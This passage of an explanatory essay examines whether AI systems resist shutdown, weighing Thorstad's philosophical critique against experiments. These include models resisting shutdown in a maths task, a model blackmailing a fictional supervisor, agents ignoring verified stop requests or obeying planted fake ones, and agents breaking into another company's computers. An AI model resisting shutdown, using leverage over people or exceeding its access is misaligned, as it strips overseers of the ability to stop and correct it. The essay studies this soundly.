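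Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person is the AI's only source of information in their game. If the AI had other sources, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. The game also begins with an AI that wants what is best for the person. The game therefore suggests how to build an AI, but gives no reason to expect a misaligned one to defer.

### Thirteen models and a maths test

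Some real models have resisted shutdown in experiments. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, its model Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor who was about to shut it down. According to Thorstad, the most comprehensive study so far is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. If it still managed to answer later problems, the researchers counted this as resistance.

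The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time when they had a task to finish and no instruction to allow the shutdown. When they were instructed to allow it, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Explaining that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task reduced Grok 4's resistance to 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

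Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates an earlier report of the same behaviour. It describes a similar test on the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stricter rule that counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied 7 per cent of the time with no warning, 84 per cent when told in advance to allow the shutdown, and in all 1,000 attempts when the instructions made clear that shutdown came before everything else.

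The team then told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. It still complied every time. The clearer instructions also removed all resistance from o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, in 500 attempts each. All three models also complied when the order to shut down came after they had finished their task. The researchers concluded that the models had resisted because it was unclear which of two instructions mattered more, and that the test gave little evidence of a wish to survive.

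The researchers did not claim that their wording would work everywhere. Even a model that complied in all 1,000 attempts could have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The model may also have treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle. When it failed to comply, its written reasoning included speculation about whether the message was part of the real challenge in a third of the cases without a warning and 89 per cent of those with one.

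Schlatter and colleagues also blame unfinished tasks, so the two teams disagree less than their headlines suggest. The remaining disagreement is about what that explanation implies. One reader of Google DeepMind's post replied that a model which avoids shutdown to finish a task is doing what instrumental convergence predicts. Explicit instructions may outweigh that reasoning today, but the reader expected the reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. One of the researchers answered that the model in the experiment was pursuing its immediate task, which is different from having a general tendency, acquired in training, to preserve itself. Resistance that comes from pursuing a task is easier to remove with a better instruction, but a company trying to stop an agent in the middle of a job still needs to remove it.

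### Tests of newer models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), tested seven newer models in October. They took recordings of AI agents doing programming jobs, rather than inventing a scenario, then cut each one off at some point and inserted a request to stop. Some recordings came from two standard tests and others from real developers' conversations. The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to news that the client had cancelled the task. Each model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator.

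Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one standard test, 3.6 per cent on the other, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 per cent in the developers' conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 per cent in any of the three. Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7 per cent, which is a concern because it is an open-weight model and nobody can recall it.

Without the signature check, most of the rates went up. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read while working. The right response to these was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

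| Model | Did not stop for a request it could check | Did not stop for a request it could not check | Stopped for a planted fake, out of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

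Gemini obeyed almost every real request, but it also obeyed most of the fake ones. An attacker could easily disable an AI that stops for anyone, and that would be a serious fault in an AI that helped run a hospital. So some apparent resistance is reasonable caution. With the signature check, Fable 5 stopped for every real request in this test, so better engineering can remove much of the conflict.

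Signatures did not prevent every failure. In the developers' conversations, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had verified the signature. Some models said they wanted to finish the job first. After receiving a warning that its budget was nearly spent and that it must stop, Kimi K3 decided to hurry.

These rates are much lower than the 88 to 95 per cent in the maths test, and GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than GPT-5 had in that test, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The models may also have known they were being tested. Two other AIs, asked how likely each transcript was to be a test, gave the standard tests average scores above 0.9 and the developers' conversations 0.79. Biyani and colleagues measured only whether a model obeyed a request it had received, so an AI that persuaded its operator never to send one would have scored perfectly. The models'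 goals also came from their instructions, so the results reveal little about a misaligned AI with hidden aims.

### What Thorstad thinks is missing

The philosopher Thorstad accepts that some AIs resist shutdown in some situations, and that this may not always be bad. He asks whether they would resist when people had asked them to stop and continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's future. Only that kind of resistance supports the claim that people could not switch off an AI in time to save themselves. He argues that, without large extra assumptions, neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show that such resistance is likely.

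He says instrumental convergence is about single goals, but an AI may have many. Staying on might help it translate a library but conflict with another goal, such as respecting what people want. To predict its behaviour, we would need to know all its goals and how it weighs them. A catastrophe would also make most goals harder to achieve. For example, an AI that runs a hospital would have nobody to treat if everyone were dead. The argument therefore works only if the AI gives human welfare no weight, or so little that something else outweighs the end of humanity.

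Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same objection to the idea that AIs will seek power. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Slight misalignment is not enough to make an AI dangerous either. For example, an AI that valued green tea a little too highly would not be a danger to anyone.

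He accepts that training can produce the wrong goal. One program that was supposed to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake. But that program was very simple, and he expects models trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge to make such mistakes less often. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused for the right moral reasons.

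Thorstad thinks the experiments do not fill the gap. The maths test put nothing at risk of significant harm, and it was one study of one task. Most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and the DeepMind researchers eliminated it in the models they tried by giving clearer instructions.

Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes what an AI would do before anyone has asked it to stop, and that a request could change its behaviour. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it prefers eating it to dropping it, but once he tells it to drop the thing, it prefers to do so. A request could affect an AI in two ways. An AI that cares about respecting people's wishes might mind ignoring the request, and Thornley's sixth assumption would then fail. Or the AI might take the request as evidence that something is wrong.

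The numbers from the off-switch game show how the second way works. The AI starts with a 10 per cent chance that its plan is bad. Suppose a person who judges correctly nine times out of ten asks it to stop. The person would correctly stop a bad plan in 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent, of all cases, and mistakenly stop a good one in 0.9 × 0.1, also 9 per cent. So after the request, the AI should think its plan is as likely to be bad as good. Carrying on then has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20, or −5, so the AI stops.

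Thorstad also examines a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about situations an AI did not meet in training. They assume the AI is equally likely to have learned any set of values that would have led it to behave perfectly during training. For each set of values that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can construct another that fits the training just as well but favours some state the AI can keep returning to. The chance that the AI prefers shutdown is therefore at most a half if there is one such state, and at most one in ten if there are nine.

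He thinks the assumption is implausible because it implies that training is useless for anything new. An AI that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either, even if it has never come across one. Similarly, an AI that has learned to honour requests to stop could also honour an unfamiliar request. He agrees that developers should include more shutdown requests in training, but says that the theorem does not show this.

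### How good are the replies?

Thorstad is right that the arguments don't prove what some people claim they do. But a gap in an argument that AI is dangerous isn't evidence that it is safe, and several of his reassurances hold only if the AI already has the right aims.

An overconfident AI may carry on even if it treats a request to stop as evidence against its plan. If it starts out 99 per cent sure of the plan, the same request from the same person raises the chance that the plan is bad only from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. The AI carries on because doing so is still worth about 7.5. An AI that doesn't care what happens to people has even less reason to listen, because a warning that its plan would hurt them does not count against the plan. Thorstad says that anyone who expects such overconfidence or indifference must argue for it. That is fair, but anyone who wants to rely on the off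 switch must also argue that the AI will be neither overconfident nor indifferent.

An AI can also give the right answer in a conversation without acting on it. GPT-4o gave up nothing by refusing to spread tumours. Most chatbots would presumably say that breaking into another company's computers to do better in a test is wrong, yet OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had turned off some of the agents' safeguards, and the harm was far from catastrophic, so the attack does not refute Thorstad. But it shows a capable modern model pursuing a goal too far, whereas Thorstad's examples of this are mostly very simple programs.

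Limiting the question to catastrophes makes the answer less useful. People will often ask an AI to stop when they only suspect that something is wrong, and the AI might not believe that a catastrophe is coming. It could refuse because it thinks its operators are mistaken, without being willing to sacrifice anyone. So its behaviour in ordinary work matters even when little is at stake. Biyani and colleagues, who published their tests after Thorstad's paper, answer part of his complaint about relying on a single task. They found that resistance was usually rare but had not disappeared.

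Thorstad remarks that most of the trouble came from one model out of thirteen. This is good evidence that developers can train models to comply. But one badly trained model could be enough to cause a disaster, and a less careful developer might build it.

### The cost of an AI that does not mind stopping

One remedy is to build an AI that has no preference about how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, train simple agents to have preferences only between outcomes that last equally long. An agent that could run for either two minutes or ten should want to use its time well in both cases, without trying to get the longer run. Thornley's theorem then gives no reason to expect the agent to interfere with the button.

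They measure this indifference, which they call neutrality, with the formula −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible run length. With two possible lengths, the score is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. They also score usefulness by comparing what the agent achieves with the most it could have achieved in the time it had. In small grid worlds where agents collect coins, the trained agents scored near the maximum on both.

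Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly on this measure of usefulness and still collect far less than it could. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or 10 by pressing a button that gives it a longer one. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and gets 10. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 5.5, but still gets a perfect score because it collects all it can in whichever run it chooses. If the longer run is worth 100 coins, the neutral agent averages 50.5 and the ordinary agent gets 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

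People value many machines partly for their ability to keep themselves running. A delivery robot with no preference about how long it ran might not recharge its battery. Thorstad calls such a loss of usefulness a "safety tax", and thinks developers should accept it only if the danger is real.

The loss is less serious if people can decide how long the AI runs, because a developer that wants a longer run can leave the machine on without the AI having to arrange it. The loss therefore falls mainly on systems that have to keep themselves running for long periods, which are also the ones whose resistance would worry people most. The off-switch game involves a similar trade-off, since extra uncertainty makes an AI easier to stop but less useful. In both cases, how much usefulness is worth giving up depends on how likely the AI is to resist, and nobody has measured that for an AI capable of causing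 a catastrophe.

Thorstad's critique concerns the design of agents and does not address the politics of a shutdown or people's dependence on AI. An AI designed to stop when its operator asks will keep running if the operator sees no reason to ask, as OpenAI's staff saw none in June, or cannot afford to lose the customers.
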